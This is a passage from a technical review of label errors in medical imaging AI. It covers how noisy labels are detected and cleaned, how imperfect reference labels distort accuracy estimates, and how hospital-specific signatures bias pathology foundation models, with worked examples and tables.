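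Survival is a harder task because a patient's label is a length of time. Chen and colleagues used scans of 524 people with head and neck cancer and held back 134 of them for testing. They measured concordance, the share of comparable pairs of patients whose order of survival a model predicts correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Concordance rose from 0.550 to 0.635 after ReCoV removed suspect patients, to 0.624 with fastReCoV, and to 0.560 when patients were removed at random.

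The gain is large for a model that had barely beaten chance. But nobody checked the removed patients' records, so the study doesn't show that their labels were wrong. A man whose small tumour killed him within months may have an accurate label. Removing him makes the remaining data easier to learn from, but it also discards one of the cases doctors would most like to understand.

Park and Park (2026), in *Task-Agnostic Noisy Label Detection via Standardized Loss Aggregation*, point out that ReCoV ignores how bad the worst fold was. Their method scores each case by its fold's loss, measured in standard deviations from that run's average, and averages the scores over all runs. They tested it by flipping labels at random in a set of about 100,000 eye photographs. With 0.5% of labels flipped, the AUC for detecting them after 1,000 runs was 0.859, against 0.765 for ReCoV. With 10% flipped, the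 AUCs were 0.574 and 0.551, both close to chance, probably because each fold then holds about 2,000 wrong labels and one more or less hardly changes its loss. More runs help, but at 10% the method was still improving after 100,000 runs.

### From artificial errors to real ones

Researchers like artificial errors because they know exactly which labels they changed, whereas real errors are harder to identify with certainty. The comparison of SEI with earlier detectors includes both kinds. The table shows F1 scores, as percentages, for finding the wrong labels.

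| Method | Prostate patches, 10% artificial errors | Skin lesions, 10% artificial errors | Chest X-rays, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | 51.9 | 38.1 | 68.9 |
| ReCoV | 59.5 | 40.9 | 74.7 |
| Best earlier method | 61.3 | 43.0 | 80.3 |
| SEI | 73.2 | 47.8 | 83.6 |

SEI beats the best earlier method by 11.9 points on the prostate patches, 4.8 on skin lesions and 3.3 on the real errors. The lead on skin lesions is much smaller than on prostate patches, so the type of image may matter as much as the type of error. The prostate test was also unusually clean because Li and colleagues kept a patch only if one tissue category covered more than 80% of it, which excluded many of the mixed patches that pathologists disagree about. The real errors came from software that extracted labels from radiology reports, and they may be easier to spot than a difference of opinion.

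*Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that tests the other approach, training despite the errors, on real disagreement. It covers federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their images, and compares plain averaging of the hospitals' models with four methods designed to handle noise. Earlier studies had tested most of these methods on artificial errors. The table shows Dice coefficients for three of the six datasets. Software produced the noisy outlines for the breast scans, and one randomly chosen reader per image produced the rest.

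| Dataset and training outlines | Plain averaging | FedSelect | IOP-FL | FedCorr | FedA3I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate tissue, consensus | 0.321 | 0.374 | 0.332 | 0.391 | 0.284 |
| Prostate tissue, noisy | 0.306 | 0.309 | 0.271 | 0.350 | 0.304 |
| Lung nodules, consensus | 0.564 | 0.571 | 0.586 | 0.544 | 0.529 |
| Lung nodules, noisy | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.469 | 0.491 |
| Breast MRI, expert | 0.683 | 0.680 | 0.698 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
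| Breast MRI, noisy | 0.631 | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.654 | 0.638 |

FedSelect ranked first overall, but plain averaging came third and beat the other two methods. IOP-FL was the only method with statistically significant gains in Dice, and those gains averaged 0.01 or less over all six datasets.

FedCorr did best on prostate tissue, where the pathologists disagreed most. However, its lead over plain averaging fell from 0.070 with consensus outlines to 0.044 with noisy ones, so the lead can't be mainly due to better handling of noise. IOP-FL's result on the breast scans is more convincing, since its lead grew from 0.015 to 0.062 when software drew the outlines.

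The benchmark had no artificial errors for comparison, so it can't measure how much advantage the methods lost. It does show that success on artificial errors is a poor reason to expect much from a method when experts disagree, so developers should try plain training first.

### Random and systematic reader error

Older research suggests that label noise matters little. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick et al., 2017) reports that networks trained to recognise handwritten digits stayed above 90% accuracy with 100 randomly labelled examples added for every correctly labelled one.

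The result makes sense because the right answer is still the most common one, as it was with the randomly shifted prostate outlines. With ten digits, 100 random labels include about ten of each, and the one correct example brings the right digit to about 11. The claim holds for random errors in a large dataset, but it depends on the right label remaining the most common for every kind of case.

Work by Hibi and colleagues seems at first to extend this to biased readers. They took 1,000 chest X-rays and flipped labels either in both directions or in only one, as a reader who over-calls pneumonia would. The AUC fell about equally fast either way, with no significant difference.

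But they chose which images to mislabel at random, and a real reader's bias depends on what the image shows. AUC also measures only how well the network ranks images. If half of all normal X-rays are randomly labelled as pneumonia, X-rays with true pneumonia still have that label more often, so the network can rank the images correctly. But it would give a typical normal X-ray about a 50% chance of pneumonia, which AUC doesn't reveal.

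*The effect of variable labels on deep learning models* separates random error in scoring breast density from two kinds of bias: some readers see an image differently, and others rank images alike but use the scale differently. For example, someone who rarely sees dense breasts may give higher scores. A developer can correct a shifted scale fairly easily if each reader has scored some of the same images, but needs an outside reference to resolve a difference of judgement.

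A bias that most readers share is worse, because the detectors then tend to flag the correct labels as errors. Suppose 70% of the pathologists who labelled a dataset overlook small areas of Gleason pattern 4 and record grade group 1. The network learns to classify such tumours as grade group 1. Confident learning, SEI and ReCoV will then tend to flag the 30% of labels that are right, and deleting those would remove the labels that counter the bias. Hibi and colleagues call it nearly impossible to correct a bias that all readers share.

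### Delete, relabel or ask an expert?

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 slides are mislabelled. A detector flags 80 of these and also 45 slides with correct labels. Deleting all 125 leaves 875 slides, 20 of them mislabelled, so the share of mislabelled slides falls from 10% to 2.3%.

Suppose 40 of the 45 correct slides belong to a rare subtype with 60 slides in the dataset, all correctly labelled. This is quite likely, because the network learns rare patterns late and such slides look like errors. Deletion removes two thirds of the subtype's slides, and the noise rate does not reflect this loss. The table compares the alternatives, assuming that each slide is either cancer or benign.

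| Action on the 125 flagged slides | Slides left | Wrong labels | Subtype slides with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 60 |
| Delete | 875 | 20 (2.3%) | 20 |
| Switch the label automatically | 1,000 | 65 (6.5%) | 20 |
| Expert review, no mistakes | 1,000 | 20 (2.0%) | 60 |
| Expert review, 10% mistakes | 1,000 | about 33 (3.3%) | about 56 |

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that aggressive deletion is justified because memorising a wrong label often does more harm than losing a correct case, especially in a large dataset with many similar cases. They have some evidence for this. When 10% of the labels on chest X-rays were flipped, cleaning with ALED cut test errors by 34%, while confident learning, a more cautious method, cut them by 6%. The argument works for common tumours, but a rare subtype has few similar cases to make up for a correct one that is deleted,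 so a developer should count the flagged slides by subtype, hospital and grade before deleting anything.

Automatic relabelling is the riskiest choice for the subtype. It leaves 40 of the 60 slides with the wrong label, and a model trained on them will learn the wrong answer for that subtype. Deletion would only have left few examples of it. Relabelling may also have harmed the performance of FedCorr, which replaces suspect labels with the model's own predictions. On retinal photographs, FedCorr scored 0.822 even when all the training outlines were clean, compared with 0.932 for plain averaging, though other parts of the method may have contributed to the lower score.

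Expert review costs 125 readings and keeps every slide. Bernhardt and colleagues developed a way of deciding which cases experts should see first, called active label cleaning. For a case with one label, the priority score is

score = −ln p(recorded label) − H(p),

where p is the model's prediction and H its entropy. The first part is high when the model contradicts the label, and the second lowers the priority of cases about which the model is unsure. A slide labelled benign that the model considers 95% likely to be cancer scores 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. If the model puts the chance at 55%, the score is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. Experts label each chosen case until one answer has a majority, and the developer can retrain the model on the corrected labels before choosing more.

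In simulations with chest X-rays and everyday photographs, this corrected labels up to four times as efficiently as reviewing cases at random. It also improved the models. On photographs with 30% of labels wrong, relabelling about a third of the training set raised accuracy from 64.1% to as much as 70.9%, while a noise-tolerant training method without new labels reached 67.0%. Bernhardt and colleagues did not test cancer images, and they simulated the experts by drawing answers from labels that people had already given.

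The score ranks clear mistakes first because they need the fewest opinions to settle. This uses a small budget well but leaves borderline cancers until last, and treatment may depend on those cases. A developer can reserve part of the budget for them and keep soft labels where the experts still disagree.

As when checking records, the reviewers should not see the model's answer, and they should read a random sample of the slides that the detector did not flag. In the example, 20 of the 875 unflagged slides are mislabelled, so a sample of 200 would include about five of them. If the reviewers come from another hospital, the sample may also reveal a habit that all the original readers shared.

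## Estimating accuracy when the reference labels contain errors

If the same clinicians label the training and test sets from the same records, both sets contain the same kinds of error. Cleaning the training labels doesn't remove the errors in the test set, which can make a model's score too low or too high and can make the worse of two models score higher.

### Independent errors

The earlier formula for random label errors can be rewritten in terms of accuracy. On a two-class task, a model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong. If a is the model's true accuracy, e is the share of wrong test labels and the two kinds of error are unrelated, then

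observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With 10% of labels wrong, a model that is truly 95% accurate scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%, and a perfect model scores 90%. A developer who knows e can recover the true accuracy:

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

Noisy labels also make the estimate less precise. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many noisy test labels give the same precision as one perfect label, assuming independent errors and a known error rate. For a model with 95% accuracy and a test set with 10% wrong labels, the usual variance formula gives about four noisy labels per perfect one.

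Errors in the reference labels distort measured accuracy more when a class is rare. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a test that correctly identifies 80% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and 80% of people without it (its specificity), and checked it against a reference that labels 90% of each group correctly. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the reference correctly labels 90 of them as diseased, but also mislabels 90 of the 900 healthy patients as diseased. The test is positive for 72 of the 90 diseased patients and 18 of the 90 healthy ones, so its sensitivity appears to be 50% (90 of 180). Its measured specificity hardly changes, at 79%.

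### Shared errors

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases and 100 wrong labels. Model A errs independently of the labels, while Model B has learned most of the labellers' mistakes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among the 900 correct labels | 855 | 880 |
| Matches among the 100 wrong labels | 5 | 80 |
| Observed accuracy | 86% | 96% |
| Cases truly right | 855 + 95 = 950 | 880 + 20 = 900 |
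| True accuracy | 95% | 90% |

The worse model wins by ten points. If s is the share of cases in which the model and the label are both wrong, then whether or not the errors are independent,

observed accuracy = a − e + 2s.

For Model A, s is 0.5%, as independence predicts. For Model B it is 8%, when independence would give 1%.

Correcting Model B's score with the independent-error formula gives (0.96 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 107.5%. This impossible result is a useful warning, but a model that reproduced fewer of the label errors would get a plausible result that was still wrong. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives similar corrections for sensitivity and specificity. These corrections require the reference's own error rates.

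Without the independence assumption, a developer can only calculate limits on a model's true accuracy. If 10% of labels are wrong, a model that scores 86% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 76% to 96%, and one that scores 96% could have a true accuracy from 86% to 94%, so the developer can't tell from the scores alone which model is better.

Even a moderate correlation between the errors of a test and those of its reference can make the test look more sensitive than it is. In a constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a correlation of 0.4 raised apparent sensitivity from 80% to 96%. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference strongly biased the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did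 not. Models A and B differ in this way, so an imperfect reference could strongly bias their comparison.

Model B's situation is common in oncology, because developers often split one set of labelled cases into training and test sets. A model that learns generalists' habit of undergrading Gleason 7 tumours, for example, then scores higher on the test. Labels can also share a model's errors when they are made from the same image the model reads. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental X-ray studies, argues that such labels are adequate if developers claim only that the model finds what experts see in the image, but not if they claim that it detects the disease.

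### Circulating tumour cells

Circulating tumour cells are cancer cells that have entered the blood, and doctors count them to follow the course of some cancers. In *Automated Classification of Circulating Tumor Cells and the Impact of Interobsever Variability* (Svensson, Hübler and Figge, 2015), eleven people, some of them beginners, judged whether each of 617 images showed one. Pairs of observers agreed on 85% of the images on average, and all eleven agreed on 365 images. The number of tumour cells each observer reported ranged from 221 to 354, partly because two of them answered "no" whenever they were unsure.

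The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a support vector machine, which separates the classes with one boundary. For the first three rows below, they gave each disputed image the label of a randomly chosen observer. The last row averages the results for each observer's own labels.

| Training images | Test images | Random forest | Support vector machine |
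|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Unanimous | 98% | 96% |
| Half unanimous, half disputed | Unanimous | 96% | 92% |
| Disputed | Unanimous | 94% | 81% |
| All | All | 86% | 86% |

Uncertain labels lowered the random forest's measured accuracy most when they were in the test set. It scored 94% on unanimous images after training only on disputed ones, but 86% when the test set also included disputed images. The support vector machine was much more sensitive to its training labels, so the finding does not apply to every algorithm.

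The unanimous images were also easier. In one image that split the observers six to five, the stain was so faint that some of them may not have seen it. Part of the difference between 98% and 86% therefore comes from the difficulty of the images rather than from the labels.

The forest's overall score of 86% gives little information about the disputed images. If the forest matched 96% of the unanimous labels in the full set, it must have matched roughly 72% of the disputed ones. Two randomly drawn labels for a disputed image matched only 68% of the time. Dropping these images gives a cleaner score, but a clinic has to count doubtful cells too, so a developer should report both scores.

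### One model and three annotators

In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Diseases in the Female Pelvis*, Knupfer, Müller and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on MRI scans of healthy wombs. The model reconstructs each new scan and flags where the reconstruction differs from the original. Its training uses no outlines of disease, so the choice of annotator can affect only the model's evaluation.

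Two experienced radiologists and one inexperienced observer outlined abnormalities in 33 patients. The researchers calculated the model's AUC, which here is the probability that it rates a point inside the outline as more abnormal than a point outside it. In one patient, the same model output had an AUC of 0.490 against the first radiologist's outline and 0.849 against the second's. The first radiologist had diagnosed adenomyosis, in which womb lining grows into the muscle, and the second had diagnosed a myoma, a benign muscle tumour.

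Across all abnormalities, the model's AUC averaged 0.632 against the radiologists and 0.702 against the inexperienced observer. For endometrial cancer, the figures were 0.515 and 0.605. The radiologists' outlines of these cancers averaged 115 and 67 ml, while the inexperienced observer's averaged 298 ml. For small cysts with sharp edges, the AUC differed little between annotators (0.881 and 0.868).

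The evidence on cancer is limited because each annotator marked only three to five endometrial cancers. The annotators also disagreed about which patients had which disease, so the averages cover different cases. But the single-patient example doesn't depend on a large sample, since the output was identical and only the reference changed.

Knupfer and colleagues suggest that their scores may underestimate the model's performance, because it might have found disease that the annotators missed. That is possible, but in the same patient the largest reconstruction error was at the border between bladder and womb, which the model may just reconstruct badly. Another reader or a tissue sample could settle this question, which the existing outlines can't resolve.

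### Is agreement between readers a ceiling?

Researchers often claim that a model can't agree with its labellers more than they agree with each other. Svensson and colleagues take a similar view and call any improvement beyond the uncertainty in the labels a type of overfitting.

A model can agree with readers more often than the readers agree with each other. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and each reader independently gives the more common one with probability q. Two readers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², while a model that always gives the more common answer agrees with a reader with probability q. If q is 0.8, the readers agree with each other 68% of the time and with the model 80%. Agreement with the model is higher because only the reader makes random errors in that comparison.

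Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two noisy annotators, each of whom labelled half of a 1,000-case training set. On new cases, the F1 was 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators. The model's advantage grew when one annotator said "yes" more readily than the other, because the model learned a compromise between them.

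Agreement between annotators was a ceiling on the model's performance in 8 of the 54 settings in Richie and colleagues' second experiment. In all eight, the annotators used information that the model didn't have, and in seven the model's answers also contained random noise. Richie and colleagues chose the settings so that the ceiling would hold in some and be exceeded in others, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how often it holds in practice. A pathology model that is given one slide could easily fall below its labellers' agreement if they also saw special stains and the patient's history.

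In practice, some models have performed better than their imperfect labels were supposed to allow. The model trained on routine Dutch prostate grades agreed with an expert panel more closely than those grades did. *Deep learning for multiclass tumor cell detection in histopathology slides* reports that models matched or exceeded pathologists at finding cells of a hereditary stomach cancer, a task on which five pathologists had a mean pairwise F1 of only 0.42.

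If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model will score about 90%. A score well above that, such as Model B's, suggests that the model shares the labels' errors or that the error rate was overestimated. Svensson and colleagues' warning is sound here, but the limit on the score is set by the labels' accuracy, not the readers' agreement. If q were the same for every image, 85% agreement between readers would put the limit at about 92%.

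A model that exceeds the readers' agreement isn't necessarily more accurate than they are, because it may have learned a bias that most of them share.

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) try to establish when a model is more accurate than the average reader. They prove that the readers' average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement, counting each reader's perfect agreement with herself. This holds if one reader being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. They also prove that a model's true accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the readers' combined label. This holds if, when the combined label is wrong, the model is right at least as often as it makes any particular error.

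Model A meets the second condition because it is right on 95 of the 100 mislabelled cases. Model B is right on only 20 and repeats the wrong label on the other 80, so its 96% is not a lower limit on its accuracy. Checking the condition requires knowing which labels are wrong, and this is a serious weakness when the same people labelled the training and test data.

### Relabelling the test set

The most direct remedy is for an outside panel to relabel the test cases without seeing any existing answers. If the test set is large, a developer may be able to afford to have only some of the cases relabelled. *Active Testing* (Nguyen, Ramanan and Fowlkes, 2018) studies how to choose which cases to check so that a few corrections give an accurate estimate.

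As in the chart reviews, checking only the labels a model disagrees with misses errors that the model and the labels share. It can also make the accuracy estimate worse. Model B disagrees with 40 labels, and a perfect panel would find 20 of them wrong. Correcting those 20 raises Model B's score from 96% to 98%, further from its true accuracy of 90%.

Adding a random sample of the cases on which they agree corrects this. If the panel checks 240 of the 960, it should find about 20 wrong labels, or 8.3%. Model B's estimated accuracy is then

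0.96 × 91.7% + 0.04 × 50% = 90%,

with a margin of about three percentage points, for 280 readings instead of 1,000.

Pooling the disagreements of several models also helps. Model A disagrees with 95 of the 100 wrong labels, so checking every case where either model disagrees with the label would find almost all of them. Model B's score would then fall to about 90%. This works only if at least one model doesn't share the labellers' errors, so a developer should include one trained on another group's labels.

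### Testing the model alongside the readers

If no trustworthy reference exists, a developer can check whether the model agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other. The developer scores each reader against a reference built from the remaining readers, as Foucart and colleagues did with the Gleason2019 data, and then scores the model against the same references.

Tolkach, Ovtcharov and colleagues (2023) used a related method in *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection*. For each grader, they averaged the quadratic kappas with every other grader. Ten pathologists graded 227 slides from Cologne, and eleven graded 159 from an Austrian hospital.

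| | Cologne | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists' average kappas | 0.62–0.80 | 0.64–0.76 |
| AI tool's average kappa | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| AI tool against the consensus, on slides where at least six pathologists agreed | 0.903 | 0.855 |

The tool's agreement was within the pathologists' range at both hospitals. The figures in the last row look better, but they exclude the slides on which the pathologists disagreed, which were a third of the Cologne slides and almost a quarter of the Austrian ones. The first two rows are a fairer summary, though they still measure agreement rather than accuracy.

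A multi-reader study can also test whether a model helps clinicians. Several clinicians read the same cases with and without its output, usually weeks apart, and the researchers compare their performance. Errors in the reference labels can distort this comparison too. A pathologist who is 92% accurate and errs independently would score 84% against the labels in the example. If she accepted Model B's answer on every case, her score would rise to 96% while her true accuracy fell to 90%.

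### Latent class models

A latent class model, such as the Dawid-Skene model, treats the true state as a hidden category and estimates it from the pattern of all the readers' answers. To evaluate a classifier this way, a developer enters the classifier's answers as if they came from another reader, and the model estimates the accuracy of each reader and of the classifier.

Two readers are too few to fit the model, because their answers on a yes-or-no task give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns: how common the disease is, and each reader's sensitivity and specificity. Three readers give seven frequencies for seven unknowns, so the model usually has a solution, but no information is left to test its assumptions. Four readers give 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves some information for testing them.

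The standard method makes the Dawid-Skene assumptions that readers' errors are independent given the true state and that every case in a class is equally difficult. Readers must also do better than chance, as otherwise there is no way to tell which hidden category is cancer. The hidden category must be the disease itself, rather than something like "looks like cancer under the microscope".

*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) lists earlier models of this kind, most of which assume independence. The example shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Suppose half the cases are cancer, errors are equally common in both classes, and Model A's errors are also independent of Model B's. The labels and Model B then agree on 96% of cases, and Model A agrees with each of them on 86%. A latent class model fits these figures perfectly and gives the following estimates.

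| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 90% | 98% |
| Model A | 95% | 87.5% |
| Model B | 90% | 98% |

The most accurate of the three gets the lowest accuracy estimate because it doesn't share the others' mistakes. Some latent class models allow for dependence between chosen readers, but they have more unknowns, so they need more readers or outside information.

### Intervals that include reader variation

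Most published confidence intervals reflect only the uncertainty from having a limited number of cases. Suppose a model agrees with five readers on 84%, 86%, 88%, 90% and 92% of the same 1,000 cases. The usual interval around the 88% average is about two percentage points either way. An interval for the average over all similar readers, based only on the differences between these five, is about four points either way. More cases would narrow the first interval but hardly change the second.

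A developer can account for uncertainty from both readers and cases by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing from the study's readers and cases at random, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. With only five readers, the resulting interval is itself uncertain.

The number of annotators matters less for clear findings. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) measured a model's performance on 100 reports against one annotator's labels and against consensus labels. The results were similar for most findings, but the single-annotator intervals were wider for rare or subjective findings.

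For doubtful cases, developers can score the model's probabilities against the distribution of readers' answers. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) found that accounting for confidence in the labels significantly changed the ranking of models on medical imaging benchmarks. They urge researchers to release every annotator's labels.

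*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends testing how far uncertainty in the labels changes the results. For example, if 5% of the labels are wrong and Model A's errors are independent of the label errors, its score of 86% implies a true accuracy of 90%, while Model B's true accuracy must be between 91% and 99%. If 10% are wrong, the same assumption gives Model A a true accuracy of 95%, while Model B's is at most 94%. A developer who doesn't know which error rate is correct therefore can't tell which model to choose.

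## Testing in new hospitals and in hidden subtypes of disease

Even with perfect labels, a model can score well by learning which hospital an image came from. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, leaving traces in the image that can reveal its source. These traces are called a site signature. If cancer is more common in one hospital's images than in another's, the signature helps to predict the diagnosis. A model that relies on it will be less accurate wherever that link is missing.

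### How a hospital becomes a shortcut

Suppose a developer has 500 slides from hospital A, 80% of them cancerous, and 500 from hospital B, 20% of them cancerous. A model that recognises only the hospital labels every slide from A cancerous and every slide from B benign. It gets 400 slides from each hospital right, so its accuracy is 80%. Holding back a random fifth of the slides for testing won't reveal the problem, because the link between hospital and diagnosis is just as strong in that fifth. If cancer is equally common at both hospitals in the test set, the model's accuracy falls to 50%.

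A real model is more likely to combine the signature with the tissue. Suppose the tissue on one slide favours cancer by 3 to 1, which would mean a 75% chance of cancer if both diagnoses were equally common. The odds of cancer in hospital B's training data were only 1 to 4. A model that uses both clues multiplies 3 by 1/4 and gets odds of 3 to 4, a 43% chance, so it classifies the slide as benign. That is the best possible answer for the training slides, so training does not correct the model's reliance on the hospital. This reliance leads to mistakes when B starts receiving more cancer patients, or when a third hospital's slides look like B's.

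The Berlin research institute BIFOLD describes a model that classified a clearly malignant patch of tissue as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) created the same situation on purpose. For four tasks in skin, breast and lung cancer, each with slides from two centres, they varied the link between diagnosis and centre in the training set from none to complete. They kept the number of training slides the same and used test slides in which diagnosis and centre were not linked. They measured the strength of the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and would be 0.6 for hospitals A and B. Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger, though two of the six models lost little accuracy on one of the breast cancer tasks.

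### The Robustness Index

All six were foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data that developers reuse for many narrower tasks. In pathology, a foundation model turns each patch of a slide into a list of numbers, called features, and a developer trains a much smaller classifier on them. If the features contain the site signature, any classifier that uses them can learn it.

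To measure this, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed the Robustness Index. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar features, its neighbours, and calculated

index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital,

with both counts added up over all patches. If 30 of the 50 neighbours typically share the cancer type and 40 share the hospital, the index is 0.75. Above 1, the cancer type shapes the features more than the hospital does.

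They tested ten models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's features identified the centre 99% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

Classification errors were also linked to the hospital a patch came from. When a nearest-neighbour classifier got a patch wrong, de Jong and colleagues checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. With five centres, 20% of these neighbours should share the patch's centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the patch.

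One weakness of this index is that a neighbour sharing both the cancer type and the hospital counts on both sides of the ratio, which pulls the result towards 1. A later version leaves such neighbours out:

index = SO / (SO + OS).

SO is the number of neighbours with the same diagnosis from another hospital, and OS is the number with another diagnosis from the same hospital. This version runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 means that diagnosis and hospital have equal influence. Virchow2 scores about 0.86, which isn't comparable with the earlier 1.2, so the lower number doesn't mean the model got worse.

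*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) used the 0-to-1 version to compare 20 models on tissue from 34 centres. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and every model had deficits. BIFOLD reports that the hospital could be identified from the features with 88% to 98% accuracy. It also reports that the best results came from larger models trained on more varied data and from models trained on text reports as well as images.

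Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that the newer index silently skips any patch with no SO or OS neighbours close by. On a set of lymph node images, only 10% to 46% of patches counted, depending on the model, so two models' scores could rest on largely different patches. They propose a margin for every patch instead:

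margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO),

where each d is the average distance to the five nearest neighbours of that kind. A negative margin means that the hospital outweighs the diagnosis.

Virchow2 had the highest median margin on the lymph node images, but 13% of its patches still had a margin of zero or below, compared with 99% for Hibou-L, the worst model. Models with higher median margins also lost less accuracy when the researchers linked diagnosis to hospital in the training data. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 at the hospitals used in training and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. The 0-to-1 index predicted the losses at the training hospitals about as well, so its shortcomings matter less for ranking models than for identifying the patients a model is likely to fail.

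### Nine prostate slides and two skin clinics

Features can also show which slide an image patch came from. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, cut nine prostate biopsies from nine patients into patches. They classified each patch as benign tissue or a Gleason pattern using the labels of the five patches with the most similar features. They searched for those five within the same slide in one test and among the other eight slides in the second.

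| Model | Accuracy within a slide | Accuracy on a new slide | Accuracy in naming the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistoEncoder | 79.6% | 59.7% | 90.3% |
| UNI | 76.7% | 51.9% | 84.6% |
| Virchow | 71.5% | 50.8% | 80.7% |
| Phikon | 74.6% | 47.7% | 84.6% |
| UNI2 | 71.5% | 47.6% | 85.0% |
| Virchow2 | 71.8% | 47.2% | 81.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 72.2% | 47.2% | 85.0% |

Accuracy fell by 19.9 to 26.9 percentage points on a new slide. The figures in the middle column are even weaker than they look, because labelling every patch as pattern 4 would give an average accuracy of about 46%.

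All nine slides came from Radboud, so differences between hospitals can't explain the fall in accuracy. Some of it may come from staining that varies from slide to slide, and some from real differences between the men's tumours, which would make the task harder for any model. HistoEncoder, the only one of the seven trained specifically on prostate tissue, was the most accurate on new slides even though its features revealed the source slide most reliably. So features that reveal the source are a warning sign, but they don't prove that a classifier relies on that information. Nine slides are also too few to rank models that differ by a point or two.

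The evidence from skin cancer is similarly mixed. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compared eight models on 621 slides of six tumour types from hospitals in Valencia and Granada, which used different scanners. It scored how tightly the slides clustered by hospital under each model. On a scale from near 0 (overlapping clusters) to 1 (complete separation), KEEP scored 0.03 and PLIP scored 0.69.

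PLIP was also the least accurate at naming the tumour type, at 67.5%. Virchow2 was the most accurate, at 86.8%, although three models clustered less by hospital. Across the eight models, clustering accounted for 35% to 43% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the classifier, but a link of that strength could easily arise by chance with so few models. PLIP's training on images from Twitter may explain its low accuracy just as well. Meseguer and colleagues trained and tested on the same two hospitals, so the study can't show how any of the models would do at a third.

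### Correcting colours, correcting features and retraining

The oldest remedy is stain normalisation, which recolours each image to match a reference slide. It doesn't correct differences in sharpness or file compression between scanners, and it may remove colour that matters for the diagnosis. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) found that the features still contained hospital signatures after normalisation.

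Batch correction instead adjusts the features, removing systematic differences between hospitals. In the comparison of 20 models, such corrections considerably reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors. But Ebbert and Della Corte note that even stain normalisation and batch correction together did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

Carretero and colleagues had worse results with ComBat, a widely used batch-correction method. They scored each set-up by its average accuracy across all strengths of the link between diagnosis and centre. ComBat lowered the score in 34 of 48 set-ups and raised it in 14, for an average loss of 0.6 points.

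The two-hospital example suggests why. Suppose a feature is 1 in cancer and 0 in benign tissue, and its average is 0.8 at hospital A and 0.2 at hospital B. Subtracting each hospital's average gives a cancer slide from A a value of 0.2 and a benign slide from B a value of −0.2. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4. ComBat is designed to preserve biological differences, but no method can fully separate the effects of disease and hospital when most of the cancers come from one hospital.

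Retraining the foundation model itself has worked better. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and accuracy on other tasks improved overall. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), the paper on a method called SPECTRA, points out that Filiot and colleagues had not disclosed their method as of September 2026, so nobody else could repeat the work.

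SPECTRA is public. It trains on tissue that another team had stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines, with the 91 resulting images aligned so that a program can find the same spot in each. Training makes a model's features for the same spot more alike across two combinations of stain and scanner, and its features for different spots less alike. It doesn't need diagnoses. All seven models improved on the index, to between 0.84 and 0.91, and their average accuracy on 38 slide-level tasks also rose. The developers used the index to decide which version of each model to keep, so the gains on it are probably slightly overstated.

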